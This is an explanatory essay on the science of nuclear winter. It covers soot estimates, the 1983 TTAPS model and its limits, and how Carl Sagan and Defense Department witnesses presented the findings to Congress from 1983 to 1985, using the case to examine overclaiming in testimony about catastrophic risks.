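# Nuclear winter testimony before Congress, the later revision of the science, and what it shows about AI warnings

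## How smoke from burning cities could cool the Earth

Nuclear winter is a period of severe, lasting cold and darkness at the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Nuclear warheads would set cities on fire, and the fires would produce soot, the black carbon in smoke, which strongly absorbs sunlight. If enough soot rises above the weather, it can shade the ground for years, even in countries that took no part in the war. The astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues described this possibility to the US Congress between 1983 and 1985. Scientists have since lowered their estimates of the cooling, then raised them again, and they still disagree. The testimony is relevant to today's warnings to legislatures about AI because it shows what can happen when a witness describes a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

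*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives a full account of how nuclear explosions could lead to failed harvests. A committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, wrote it at the request of Congress. The committee set aside radioactive fallout and divided the rest into six stages: the weapons and their targets, the fires, the rise and travel of the smoke, the response of the climate, the damage to ecosystems and the damage to societies. Each stage has its own uncertainty, and the committee notes that the total uncertainty grows from one stage to the next.

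### From warhead to fire

How much burns depends first on how many warheads go off, how powerful they are and where they land. The National Academies propose four cases for modellers: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400, a regional war of 150, and a single detonation. They add that the real numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half. Only 400 of the 2,000 warheads in the largest case, and 20 of the 150 in the regional war, land in or near urban areas. Location strongly affects the amount of smoke because American cities average 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, while grassland carries about half a kilogram.

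A warhead detonated at or near the surface to destroy a buried target throws up more dust than one detonated well above the ground to damage a wide area. But for weapons of a megaton or less, the fires can put far more material into the air than the mushroom cloud does.

A warhead's fireball gives off a pulse of light and heat, about ten seconds long for a one-megaton weapon, that can ignite wood or plastic kilometres away if nothing stands in between. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and wrecking equipment. But the blast can also blow out flames and bury fuel under concrete. The National Academies cite an older estimate that rubble may cut the initial fires by as much as 30 to 40% in some cases. Researchers know little about how the rubble burns afterwards.

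Many fires can merge into a firestorm. Hot air rises in a single column and draws wind inward from all sides, so the fire stays in place and burns nearly everything inside it. In a conflagration, the wind instead drives a front of flame across the city. The usual criteria for a firestorm are about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. These criteria come from a handful of wartime fires, and the fuel threshold is the estimate for Hiroshima. The fire at Nagasaki was about a quarter the size of Hiroshima's, perhaps because Nagasaki had less fuel, more firebreaks, and hills that shielded parts of the city from the heat.

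### Soot as a product of five numbers

The amount of soot that such fires would leave in the air is a product:

**soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit area × fraction burned × soot per unit of fuel × fraction that escapes rainout**

Scientists developed the first four terms to estimate smoke from burning vegetation. The fifth accounts for rain removing some of the smoke as it rises. The National Academies collect published values for all five terms, and these values vary widely.

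| Term | Published values |
|---|---|
| Area burned | 3.9 km² (Darmstadt) to 20.7 km² (Dresden) for firestorms of the Second World War |
| Fuel per unit area | 14–21 kg/m² across US cities as a whole; 100–625 kg/m² in city centres |
| Fraction burned | 0.19 to 0.75 in earlier studies of cities; nearly 1 in a firestorm |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 0.5 g for forests; 7.7 g for buildings; 20 g in some studies of nuclear war |
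| Fraction that escapes rainout | roughly 0.67 to 0.8 in two modelling studies |

A fire like Hiroshima's, which covered 11.65 square kilometres with an estimated 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, has about 454,000 tonnes of fuel. If all of it burns and each kilogram yields 20 grams of soot, the fire produces about 9,100 tonnes of soot. If rain removes 20% of that, about 7,300 tonnes stay in the atmosphere. Modellers measure soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, so it would take nearly 700 such fires to reach 5 Tg. If only half the fuel burns and each kilogram yields 7.7 grams of soot, the figure recommended for burning buildings, the same fire leaves about 1,400 tonnes in the atmosphere. A dense city centre with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre would multiply that amount by about two and a half.

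Errors in the five terms also multiply. If each term is double its true value, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, times the true value. If the errors are independent and as likely to be low as high, they partly cancel, and the typical error is closer to a factor of five. But the errors may not be independent. A modeller who picks the worst plausible value for every term, which may be sensible in safety planning, pushes all five errors in the same direction, and so does a modeller who always picks the mildest.

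### Height, rain and time

Wildfires and other vegetation fires emit roughly 2 to 4 Tg of black carbon worldwide each year, according to estimates quoted by the National Academies. That is not far below the 5 Tg that modellers often assign to a regional nuclear war, but these fires do not cause a global winter, largely because most of their smoke does not rise high enough into the atmosphere.

The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, reaches a height of about 7 kilometres at the poles and 16 to 20 at the equator. Air there generally grows colder with height, so warm air from below can keep rising, and clouds and rain form. Cloud droplets and falling rain capture particles, and the rain carries them to the ground. This report calls both processes rainout, although specialists use the word only for capture inside clouds. Particles that water can wet stay in the troposphere for about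 a week.

In the stratosphere, the layer above, air grows warmer with height because ozone absorbs sunlight. Warm air above cold air does not readily mix with it, and the layer is too dry for rain. Particles therefore come down only through gravity and a slow global circulation. Based on volcanic eruptions, the National Academies report that this usually takes one to several years.

An intense fire can send smoke directly into the stratosphere. As the rising air cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which can lift the plume several kilometres higher. The condensed water also washes out some of the soot, a process the National Academies call a major unknown. Weaker fires may barely affect the climate, since plumes that rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had negligible effects in simulations from 2020.

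Smoke that stops a little short of the stratosphere may still get there by self-lofting. Sunlight heats the dark particles, they heat the air around them, and the warmed air rises and carries them up. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, when some of the smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March, though most of it stayed below about 22 kilometres. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke from those fires reached the stratosphere, with an error margin nearly as large as the estimate.

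Smoke from Australian wildfires is an imperfect guide to smoke from burning cities. Only about 2.5% of the wildfire smoke was black carbon, and most of the rest was organic material, which absorbs less sunlight. Some simulations of nuclear war assume the smoke is pure black carbon, which would rise faster and higher and stay up longer. Nobody has established what mixture a burning modern city would produce.

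Once the smoke is aloft, winds carry it around the globe at its own latitude within months. In simulations of a war in the northern mid-latitudes, the amount of smoke over the middle and high southern latitudes peaks about two years later. Models differ on how long the smoke then remains. The National Academies note that the same 5 Tg of soot falls to 37% of its starting amount in two or three years in one model and about eight years in another. After five years, some 8 to 19% of the soot would be left in the first model and more than half in the second.

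### How much light gets through

Optical depth is a unitless measure of how strongly a layer dims direct light. Each increase of 1 in depth divides the direct sunlight that gets through by *e* (about 2.718), so a depth of 1 lets through 37%, a depth of 2 14%, and a depth of 3 5%. The depth equals the grams of soot above each square metre multiplied by the area of light that one gram blocks, which the National Academies call its extinction per unit mass.

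Suppose a gram of soot blocks 5 square metres of light, a round number somewhat below the values some climate modellers have used. Half the Earth's surface is about 255 trillion square metres. If 150 Tg of soot spreads evenly over that half, each square metre has 0.59 grams above it. The optical depth is then 0.59 × 5, or about 2.9, and roughly 5% of the direct sunlight gets through. If 5 Tg spreads evenly over the whole globe instead, each square metre has about 0.01 grams above it. The optical depth is then 0.05, and about 95% of the direct sunlight gets through.

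Full simulations give a similar result for the smaller case. In the simulations that the National Academies compared, each teragram (Tg) of soot cut sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre, as long as the load stayed below about 5 Tg. At that rate, 5 Tg would remove 13 or 14 of the roughly 185 watts per square metre that reach the surface on average, or about 7%. The reduction is not proportional for larger loads, because the first 150 Tg over a hemisphere would leave only 5% of the direct light, and a second 150 Tg could remove at most that 5%.

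The soot masses in the two examples differ by a factor of 30. Doubling each of the five terms in the soot product would change the result by slightly more, a factor of 32. So errors of no more than a factor of two in each term, all in the same direction, could make the difference between a hemisphere in deep gloom and a planet with slightly dimmer sunlight.

### Cold and crops

When smoke blocks sunlight, the surface cools until the heat it loses again matches the heat it receives. Land cools faster than the ocean because soil stores about as much heat as one metre of seawater, while the well-mixed top layer of the ocean is nearly 70 metres deep. Land therefore responds within a month, and the upper ocean over roughly a decade. In simulations reviewed by the National Academies, global cooling is deepest two to four years after a war that lofts several teragrams of smoke. Land cools two to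 four times as much as the sea, and continental interiors cool more than coasts.

Two feedbacks deepen the cold. Snow and sea ice spread, reflecting more sunlight, and colder air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Rainfall also declines because less water evaporates from a cooler surface.

Crops then face cold, dim light and changed rainfall all at once, and food production can fall even in places far from any target. The size of the drop depends on how cold it gets and for how long. Climate modellers Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, describe the severe case, in which temperatures are below freezing for years, even in summer. In the later 1980s some scientists preferred the label "nuclear autumn" for a milder, shorter cooling, which could still ruin harvests.

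### Two kinds of model, and the meaning of overclaiming

The simplest way to calculate the cooling is to treat the atmosphere as a single average column of air. This one-dimensional model calculates how sunlight and heat move up and down through the column's layers. TTAPS, a 1983 study named after its five authors' initials, used one. Such a model needs little computing power and is good for testing how temperature responds to smoke at different heights. But it has no winds, oceans or geography, so it cannot show how the sea keeps coasts warm or how the thickness of the smoke varies between regions.

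A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations of fluid motion across it. The calculation produces winds, seasons and the contrast between land and sea, and later versions add an ocean that responds to the cold. If the modelled smoke can absorb sunlight and move with the air, the model can also simulate self-lofting.

A climate model needs a source term, which describes the amount, kind and height of the smoke at the start. Physicists understand well how light passes through a layer with known properties, but the National Academies place some of the larger uncertainties in the fires and their emissions. A simulation can therefore be a good guide to what 150 Tg of soot would do without being evidence that a war would put that much into the stratosphere.

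A witness who treats those two questions as one is likely to overclaim, which means stating something with more confidence, precision or severity than the evidence at the time supports. Suppose a scientist tells a committee that a war will cool the continents by 20 degrees, when the soot estimate behind that figure could be wrong by a factor of 30. That scientist has overclaimed, even if better studies later arrive at 20 degrees. A second scientist testifies that, on the best calculations available, 150 Tg of soot would cool the continents by that much, but that nobody yet knows whether the fires could loft so much. This scientist has not overclaimed, even if later research lowers the soot estimate to 5 Tg. A third who used the same evidence to promise that no winter could follow would also be overclaiming.

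## The 1983 calculation and how it reached the public

Until the early 1980s, scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war paid little attention to smoke. The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* (1975) examined how a 10,000-megaton war would affect countries far from the explosions. (One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Its main concern was ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. The heat of a fireball turns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone if they reach the stratosphere. The US arms control agency summarised the estimates in a booklet, now online as Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The booklet put the loss at 30 to 70% of the ozone in the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40% in the Southern, with recovery in about three to ten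 years.

The committee also considered dust. It reasoned by analogy with volcanoes, according to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, by scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 had cooled the hemisphere by a fraction of a degree at most, and the committee expected dust from a war to do about the same. It did not consider smoke from fires.

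Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the issue of smoke in 1982. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had asked the two atmospheric chemists to review what a nuclear war would do to the air. Their scenario had nearly 15,000 warheads, about 5,000 of which fell on some 1,100 cities. While rechecking the effects on ozone, they realised that burning forests, cities, and oil and gas supplies could produce enormous amounts of smoke. Their article in the academy's journal, Ambio, estimated only the smoke from forests. They wrote that the climate might suffer, but they did not calculate whether the surface would warm or cool.

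### From Mars to burning cities

The TTAPS team came to the problem from planetary science. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday newspaper supplement Parade, Sagan (1983) traced their work to the spacecraft Mariner 9, which reached Mars in late 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the upper air and left the ground unusually cold. Months later the dust had settled and both temperatures had returned to normal. Sagan and his colleagues found that they could calculate the ground temperature from the amount of dust in the air.

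Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon then applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth. They calculated that a major eruption would cool the globe by a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. Neither test could show how much smoke a burning city would produce.

Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and Thomas Ackerman joined them. The group was already reassessing the 1975 report when it heard about Crutzen and Birks's work, and it added smoke to the calculation. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) published the results in Science, in what became known as the TTAPS paper.

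They linked three models. The first used a list of explosions, with their yields, heights and targets, to estimate the dust and smoke produced. The second followed the particles as they collided, stuck together, sank and washed out in rain. The third, the one-dimensional model, calculated how the remaining particles changed the temperature of the air and the ground. Physics Today reported in 1985 that the group assumed the particles spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

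The group ran roughly 50 cases, ranging from 100 megatons to 25,000 megatons, about twice the yield of all the nuclear weapons then in existence. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan's article in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, gives the inputs for several of them. The table shows three of these cases, with results from his two articles.

| | Baseline war | Attack on missile silos | Attack on 100 cities |
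|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 5,000 megatons | 3,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Yield of each warhead | 0.1–10 megatons | 1–10 megatons | 0.1 megatons |
| Share of yield exploded at the surface | 57% | 50% | none |
| Share of yield on cities or industry | 20% | none | all |
| Particles | dust and smoke | dust only | smoke only |
| Result on land | −25 °C, and months below freezing | cooling of roughly 10 °C or more | almost as severe as the baseline, with recovery within 300 days |

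The smoke from each urban zone in the baseline is the area burned, times the fuel consumed per square metre, times the fraction of that fuel that rose as smoke. The inner cities produced about 13 Tg, from 12,000 square kilometres burned, 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre and a smoke fraction of 1.1%. The suburbs produced about 124 Tg, or some 90% of the urban smoke, from 230,000 square kilometres, 15 kilograms per square metre and a smoke fraction of 3.6%. The Livermore scientists put the baseline total at more than 200 Tg, and forest fires account for at least part of the difference. The Livermore scientists objected that TTAPS had assumed average forest cover around every military target, when most American missile fields lie in farmland or prairie.

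Sagan and his colleagues deliberately made the silo attack mild in one respect by assuming that nothing caught fire. Each megaton raised 25,000 tons of fine dust into the upper atmosphere. Even without fires, the calculated cooling was comparable to that of an ice age, although it would last months or a few years instead of millennia.

Sagan told Parade's readers that the 100-megaton case was perhaps the greatest surprise. It used less than 1% of the world's arsenal, but every warhead fell on a city centre full of fuel. The result also depended on the group's assumption that 3.3% of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the share it had assumed for inner cities in the baseline. If 1,000 warheads each burned 30 square kilometres of city centre, the fires would produce about 100 Tg of smoke at that rate, compared with about 33 Tg at the baseline rate.

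Sagan's figure of −25 °C in Parade is at the cold end of the range in the abstract of the Science paper, *Nuclear winter*, which gives final temperatures of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons and describes the results as "necessarily imprecise". *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by the same five authors, restates the 1983 results as temperature drops of 10 to 25 °C for land on average and 30 to 35 °C for the interiors of continents. Sagan's figure therefore describes the interiors, though he told Parade's readers that it applied to all land except "narrow strips of coastline".

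### What the model left out

The TTAPS model had no winds, no ocean that could warm the land, and no seasons. The group knew this, and Sagan explained in Foreign Affairs which way he expected several of the errors to skew the results.

Sagan reported preliminary estimates that winds would reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". The same winds would spread the smoke to the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, making conditions there worse.

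Sagan expected the sea to cool by only a few degrees, but the model treated land and ocean separately, so the land received none of the sea's heat. This error also made the calculated land temperatures too low, especially near coasts.

The effect of leaving out the seasons is harder to assess. The calculation used yearly averages for both sunlight and starting temperature. The Livermore scientists noted that this starting temperature was well below normal summer values in the middle of a continent, so the same drop would leave summer temperatures higher than the calculation showed. If an inland region were at 25 °C in July, a drop of 38 °C would take it to −13 °C, but if winds reduced that drop by 30%, the region would end up just below freezing. However, summer sunlight is stronger, so blocking it could cause a larger drop. A model without seasons could not determine how cold a summer would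 get, yet Sagan wrote in Parade that the land would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war".

Other simplifications probably made the results too mild. The model let rain remove particles from the whole troposphere, although the upper part may be very dry. It also left out how smoke would heat the lower atmosphere, making it as stable as the stratosphere and slowing the particles' fall. Sagan thought this effect could make the worst of the cold and darkness last more than a year, but he also left it out of his later discussion.

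Readers of Foreign Affairs could therefore see that the errors ran in both directions, and they had a figure for one of them. Parade's readers got less information. Sagan told them that the group might have missed something and that the effects could be "more modest than we calculate". But he also wrote that the group's work included calculating how the particles spread "in longitude and latitude", which a one-dimensional model cannot do.

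### The biologists and human extinction

In a companion paper in the same issue of Science, Paul Ehrlich and 19 other scientists, mostly biologists and ecologists but also Sagan, examined how the climate TTAPS predicted would affect living things. They wrote that the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" and, in a statement that became famous, that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

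The biologists reasoned that, besides cold and hunger, survivors would face darkness, radiation, toxic smoke and, once the air cleared, more ultraviolet light, all while farming and medicine were collapsing. Tropical species would be especially vulnerable because they rarely experience large changes in temperature. The biologists also feared that several stresses together would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, radiation and ultraviolet light might weaken immune systems just as epidemics spread. Sagan acknowledged that nobody had tested this combination of stresses, even in an aquarium.

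"Cannot be excluded" is a weak claim, since it can be true of even very improbable outcomes. Sagan used stronger words, writing of "a real possibility" of extinction in Parade and "a real danger" in Foreign Affairs. Neither article gives a probability, and the TTAPS climate calculation could not provide one.

Later accounts blurred the difference further. The abstract in NASA's catalogue entry for Turco and colleagues includes the claim that many species, "including humans, may not survive the war". Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* includes a version of the biologists' sentence inside a quotation from the TTAPS paper. A reader of either could think that a climate model had predicted human extinction.

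### Publicity before publication

The TTAPS team circulated a draft in the spring of 1983. From 22 to 26 April, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the findings, and 40 biologists assessed the implications for life on Earth. According to Smithsonian magazine, Science had accepted the paper before Sagan took the story to the press.

On Sunday 30 October, Parade carried Sagan's article to more than 10 million readers. The scientists presented the findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. Science published the two papers on 23 December, and Foreign Affairs published his policy argument that winter. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), the Science paper started a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted for the rest of the decade.

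The conference came days after the United States invaded Grenada. In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of the conference's promoters argued that the invasion had helped it get publicity, because the military restricted coverage of the invasion and reporters came home needing another story.

Outside scientists had thus scrutinised the work seriously before the public heard of it, but those who had not seen the draft then had to wait nearly eight weeks for the full paper. Critics of the publicity later emphasised that it came before the paper. Until the paper appeared, people had to rely on Sagan's description of how far other scientists agreed. He told Parade's readers that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results, and that they still argued only about "points of detail".

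In Foreign Affairs, Sagan cited half a dozen calculations that confirmed the results and wrote that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had come to similar conclusions. The Academy did not announce the panel's report until December 1984. The panel confirmed that a nuclear winter was possible but stressed how wide the range of uncertainty was.

Some of the support came from inside the weapons establishment. An account by the National Security Archive, reposted by Portside (2024), describes an internal Livermore study from 1983, which estimated that the Northern Hemisphere would lose at least 90% of the light reaching its surface and that land would cool by up to 30 °C. But the Livermore scientists later called the agreement between groups "somewhat deceptive". Most of the new calculations had taken their smoke estimates from Crutzen and Birks or from TTAPS, so they tested how the climate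 would respond to the smoke but largely did not test how much smoke there would be.

Sagan became the public face of the work mainly because he was famous. He had presented the television series *Cosmos* and won a Pulitzer Prize, and millions of Americans knew him. The group expected a political fight, so it needed someone prominent. Smithsonian magazine cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, as saying that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper.

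Three of the five authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and NASA feared that the government might retaliate by cutting its funding. Sagan's biographer Keay Davidson describes the director of Ames, Clarence Syvertson, as terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. When Syvertson objected to the work, Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to back down. Some officials believed that the United States could win a nuclear war, or at least survive one, and Sagan thought a scientific paper alone would not change their minds. He told colleagues planning the Galileo space probe that he would have little time for it because he was concentrating on "saving the world from nuclear holocaust".

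### A threshold for the world's arsenals

Sagan opened the Foreign Affairs article by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims about matters where less is at stake. Later in the article he argued that when a matter is this grave and uncertain, it is wise to consider the worst, especially if its probability is not extremely small. These statements are compatible because believing a prediction can require more evidence than preparing for it. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. A temperature that includes a safety margin can help people decide what to do, but it will mislead anyone who takes it for the best estimate.

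He argued for caution partly because scientists had underestimated fallout and overlooked damage to the ozone layer. He wrote that the effects they missed had "almost always tended toward the worst". There were exceptions. Crutzen and Birks had suggested that a war might cause smog like that of Los Angeles, but the Livermore scientists later found that smoke would block the sunlight that smog needs to form. Estimates of ozone loss also fell as the superpowers moved to smaller warheads, whose fireballs carry less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere.

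Sagan also argued that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions, because it would prevent all future generations. He estimated that about 500 trillion people were still to come, assuming a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and another ten million years for the species. On this count, the loss would be about a million times greater than in such a war. Such an argument can justify action even when extinction is very unlikely, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

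Sagan then used the climate results to estimate how many warheads it would take to cause a climatic catastrophe. In the TTAPS calculations, severe effects began at about 100 Tg of smoke in the troposphere, or a similar mass of fine dust in the stratosphere. A few hundred explosions over cities could produce that much smoke, and 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at the surface could produce that much dust. From these figures he put the threshold at "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads.

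The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for targets in each other's homeland. Reducing the total to 2,000 would have meant eliminating 89% of them, and reducing it to 500 about 97%. Sagan called for a cut of more than 90%. The diplomat George Kennan had proposed halving the arsenals first and eventually cutting them by more than 84%. Sagan thought about 1,000 warheads would still deter an attack, since governments had considered forces of that size sufficient in the 1950s and 1960s.

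The threshold also meant that a superpower launching a surprise attack could bring the winter on itself, even if the victim never fired back. Each side had over a thousand land-based missiles, plus bomber bases and command posts. Destroying them would take two or three warheads per target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all, which is above the threshold. Missile defences would not remove the danger. Sagan's optimistic estimate was that 5% of warheads would get through, or 900 out of 18,000.

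Sagan considered whether the superpowers could keep large arsenals without risking nuclear winter by switching to small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. He conceded that exploding several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. But he argued that the new warheads would be ideal for a first strike, and that the old ones would remain in place during a long and dangerous changeover.

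A greater difficulty for the argument is that the threshold depended on the amount of smoke, which was uncertain. The Livermore scientists judged that less than 50 Tg would probably have mainly regional effects, while more than about 300 Tg would probably affect much of both hemispheres. Sagan's 100 Tg lies between those amounts, where the outcome depended strongly on the kind of smoke, its height, the season and other factors. The number of warheads needed to reach 100 Tg was just as uncertain. With the baseline's figure for smoke from inner cities, producing the same amount of smoke as in the 100-city case would take three times as many warheads.

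Sagan acknowledged that the threshold was uncertain and depended on targeting. He saw this as a reason for deeper cuts, and wrote that a prudent government would assume a threshold below 500 warheads.

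## What Congress was told, 1983 to 1985

Members of Congress met at least five times between December 1983 and October 1985 to hear about nuclear winter. Sagan told them how cold the land could become, how reliable he thought the calculations were and how far the superpowers should cut their arsenals. Defense Department officials accepted much of his physics, but they put more weight on the uncertainties than he did and rejected his advice on weapons.

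| Date | Session | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1983 | Senate forum led by Edward Kennedy, Mark Hatfield and Claiborne Pell | Sagan, Paul Ehrlich, Jack Geiger, Lewis Thomas and four Soviet visitors |
| 11–12 July 1984 | Joint Economic Committee, with Senator William Proxmire presiding | Sagan; Richard Wagner of the Defense Department |
| 12 September 1984 | A House science subcommittee | Sagan, Stephen Jay Gould, Edward Teller and Soviet climate scientists |
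| 14 March 1985 | The same subcommittee, jointly with one from the House interior committee | Sagan; Richard Perle of the Defense Department; two panels of scientists and political scientists |

Sagan and the Defense Department had publicly stated their positions on nuclear winter before the Senate Armed Services Committee took up the subject in October 1985.

### A forum before the paper appeared

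The December session was a forum, not a formal committee hearing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), Senator Kennedy invited a Soviet delegation to speak at a "Kennedy-Hatfield forum". The federation's newsletter also uses "hearing" and "testify", but it names no committee. The federation was not a neutral observer, since it lobbied for arms control and hosted the delegation.

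The forum took place 15 days before Science published the TTAPS paper, so senators heard what the findings might mean for arms control before most scientists could check the paper's methods.

One of the Soviet visitors, Vladimir Alexandrov, had calculated the cooling with a colleague, G. L. Stenchikov, using a three-dimensional model that could represent the geography TTAPS had left out. They got similar results. But they took their figures for how much sunlight the Earth would lose, and for how long, from Crutzen and Birks's 1982 article. Like most of the other early calculations, theirs therefore tested how the climate would respond to that much darkness, not whether burning cities would cause it.

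Most of the remarks that the Federation of American Scientists reported were about weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, supported a freeze as a first step, meaning that both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals or improving them. Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a science programme on Soviet television, said that "the choice is one freeze or another". But a freeze would have left every existing warhead in place, and Sagan estimated that there were already many more than it would take to cause a nuclear winter.

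Ehrlich wanted deeper cuts. He said that 5,000 weapons would still be "far above threshold", although he acknowledged that nobody knew exactly where the threshold was. He could hold both views only if he was confident that the threshold was well below 5,000. Sagan's rough estimate of 500 to 2,000 warheads supported him. But if each warhead produced a third as much smoke as Sagan assumed, and smoke caused most of the cooling, the range would become 1,500 to 6,000.

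Kennedy ended the session by calling the arsenals a "doomsday machine" that had to be dismantled. He and Hatfield had been campaigning for a nuclear freeze since 1982, so the climate findings gave him a new argument for disarmament, which he already supported.

### Sagan before the Joint Economic Committee

The Joint Economic Committee held formal hearings on 11 and 12 July 1984. Proxmire asked only what would follow if the findings were right, and said the panel would not assess whether they were. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington weighs nuclear winter*, he noted that nobody had proved the findings, but complained that the government had mostly ignored them. He wanted to know what the government should do and how long that should take.

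The answer to Proxmire's question depends partly on how likely the findings are to be right, even if legislators have good reason to leave atmospheric physics to others. A government that expects a nuclear winter after almost any large war might redesign its forces to avoid one, while a government that thinks the chance is small might pay for research first. Because Proxmire had set the question of validity aside, the witnesses could move directly from describing the climate effects to discussing weapons, and they had to raise any doubts about the findings themselves.

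Sagan presented the scientific case with slides on the first day. According to the Monitor, witnesses said that soot was a greater danger than blast and that temperatures would fall to 5 °F (−15 °C) or lower while snow fell for months. The −15 °C figure is at the milder end of the range in the TTAPS paper's abstract, which runs down to −25 °C.

The newspaper column is better evidence of what newspaper readers learned about the hearing than of what the witnesses said. It reported that the seas would freeze, but Sagan had written in Foreign Affairs that he expected the sea to cool by only a few degrees. It also listed the physicist Andrei Sakharov as a witness, although the Soviet government was then confining him to the city of Gorky.

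Sagan told the committee that the calculations were "conservative", which in science usually means more likely to understate an effect than to exaggerate it. His article in Foreign Affairs had described errors in both directions. Someone who heard only that word would not have known that some of the largest known errors exaggerated the cold.

He also said that scientists could get the climate effects "to the first order rather well". A first-order estimate gives the approximate size of an effect and leaves smaller corrections for later. This reasonably describes the easier part of the problem, calculating how much a known quantity of smoke would dim the sun and cool the ground. It does not fit the amount of smoke, because TTAPS had used figures for city centres that differed by a factor of three, which is too much to treat as a small correction.

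Sagan put the threshold for a nuclear winter at a few hundred to a few thousand weapons and said that nobody knew it precisely. If that means 300 to 3,000, the range spans a factor of ten. He gave a narrower range in Foreign Affairs of 500 to 2,000, which spans a factor of four.

He advised deep cuts in the arsenals. This was consistent with his being unsure of the threshold, because even 3,000 warheads would have been only a sixth of the superpowers' strategic total.

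He also argued that it did not matter which side had the larger arsenal. In The Christian Science Monitor's version, he compared the superpowers to two men standing in six inches of gasoline, one with a six-inch match and the other with a match twice as long. The comparison shows why a larger arsenal would be useless if any large attack also ruined the attacker. But it depends on the gasoline catching fire, and climate research still had to establish how likely a large attack was to ruin the attacker.

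### Wagner's dozen variables

Richard Wagner testified for the Defense Department on the second day. He listed about a dozen uncertain variables but still expected most nuclear war scenarios to lead to a nuclear winter.

This is consistent, because an outcome can be likely even when nobody can calculate its size. But if twelve independent factors multiply together to give the amount of smoke, and each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of about eleven, even though the errors would partly cancel. The baseline war in the TTAPS study produced a little over 200 Tg of smoke, only about twice the amount at which Sagan expected severe effects to begin, so a much smaller error could take the smoke below that level.

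In his slide presentation on 11 July, Sagan described the calculations as conservative and the climate effects as fairly well understood. The next day he agreed with Wagner that a range of outcomes was possible, and that a nuclear war might affect the climate much less than he had shown.

A scientist can present a central estimate one day and discuss its range the next without changing his mind. Still, a legislator needs to hear the mild end of the range along with the estimate, particularly if the witness also recommends scrapping most of the country's strategic warheads. Anyone who attended only the first day would have heard Sagan say that the threshold was imprecise, but would have had less reason to doubt how severe a nuclear winter would be.

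Wagner's testimony also gave Sagan some support. Wagner, whose department would have to give up the weapons, said he expected a nuclear winter in most scenarios. The department's report to Congress eight months later was much less definite.

### Dinosaurs, dust and Section 1107

On 12 September 1984 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing to inform members about what a nuclear winter would be like (US House of Representatives, *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war*, 1984). The witnesses included Sagan, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Scientists warned that a nuclear war could repeat the disruption of climate and life that ended the age of the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. They also acknowledged that they knew the effects of a single explosion well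 but knew little about how the effects of many explosions would overlap.

In his report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger (1985) traced the scientific history of the comparison with the dinosaurs. He recounted that scientists proposed in 1980 that dust from a meteor impact had led to the extinction of more than half of all species. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences began to discuss what this meant for nuclear war. In April 1982 it convened a panel on the dust that nuclear explosions would raise, and someone at the meeting brought up the newly discovered problem of smoke. The impact theory gave scientists a reason to study dark skies as a cause of extinction, but it could not show how dark a war would make the sky.

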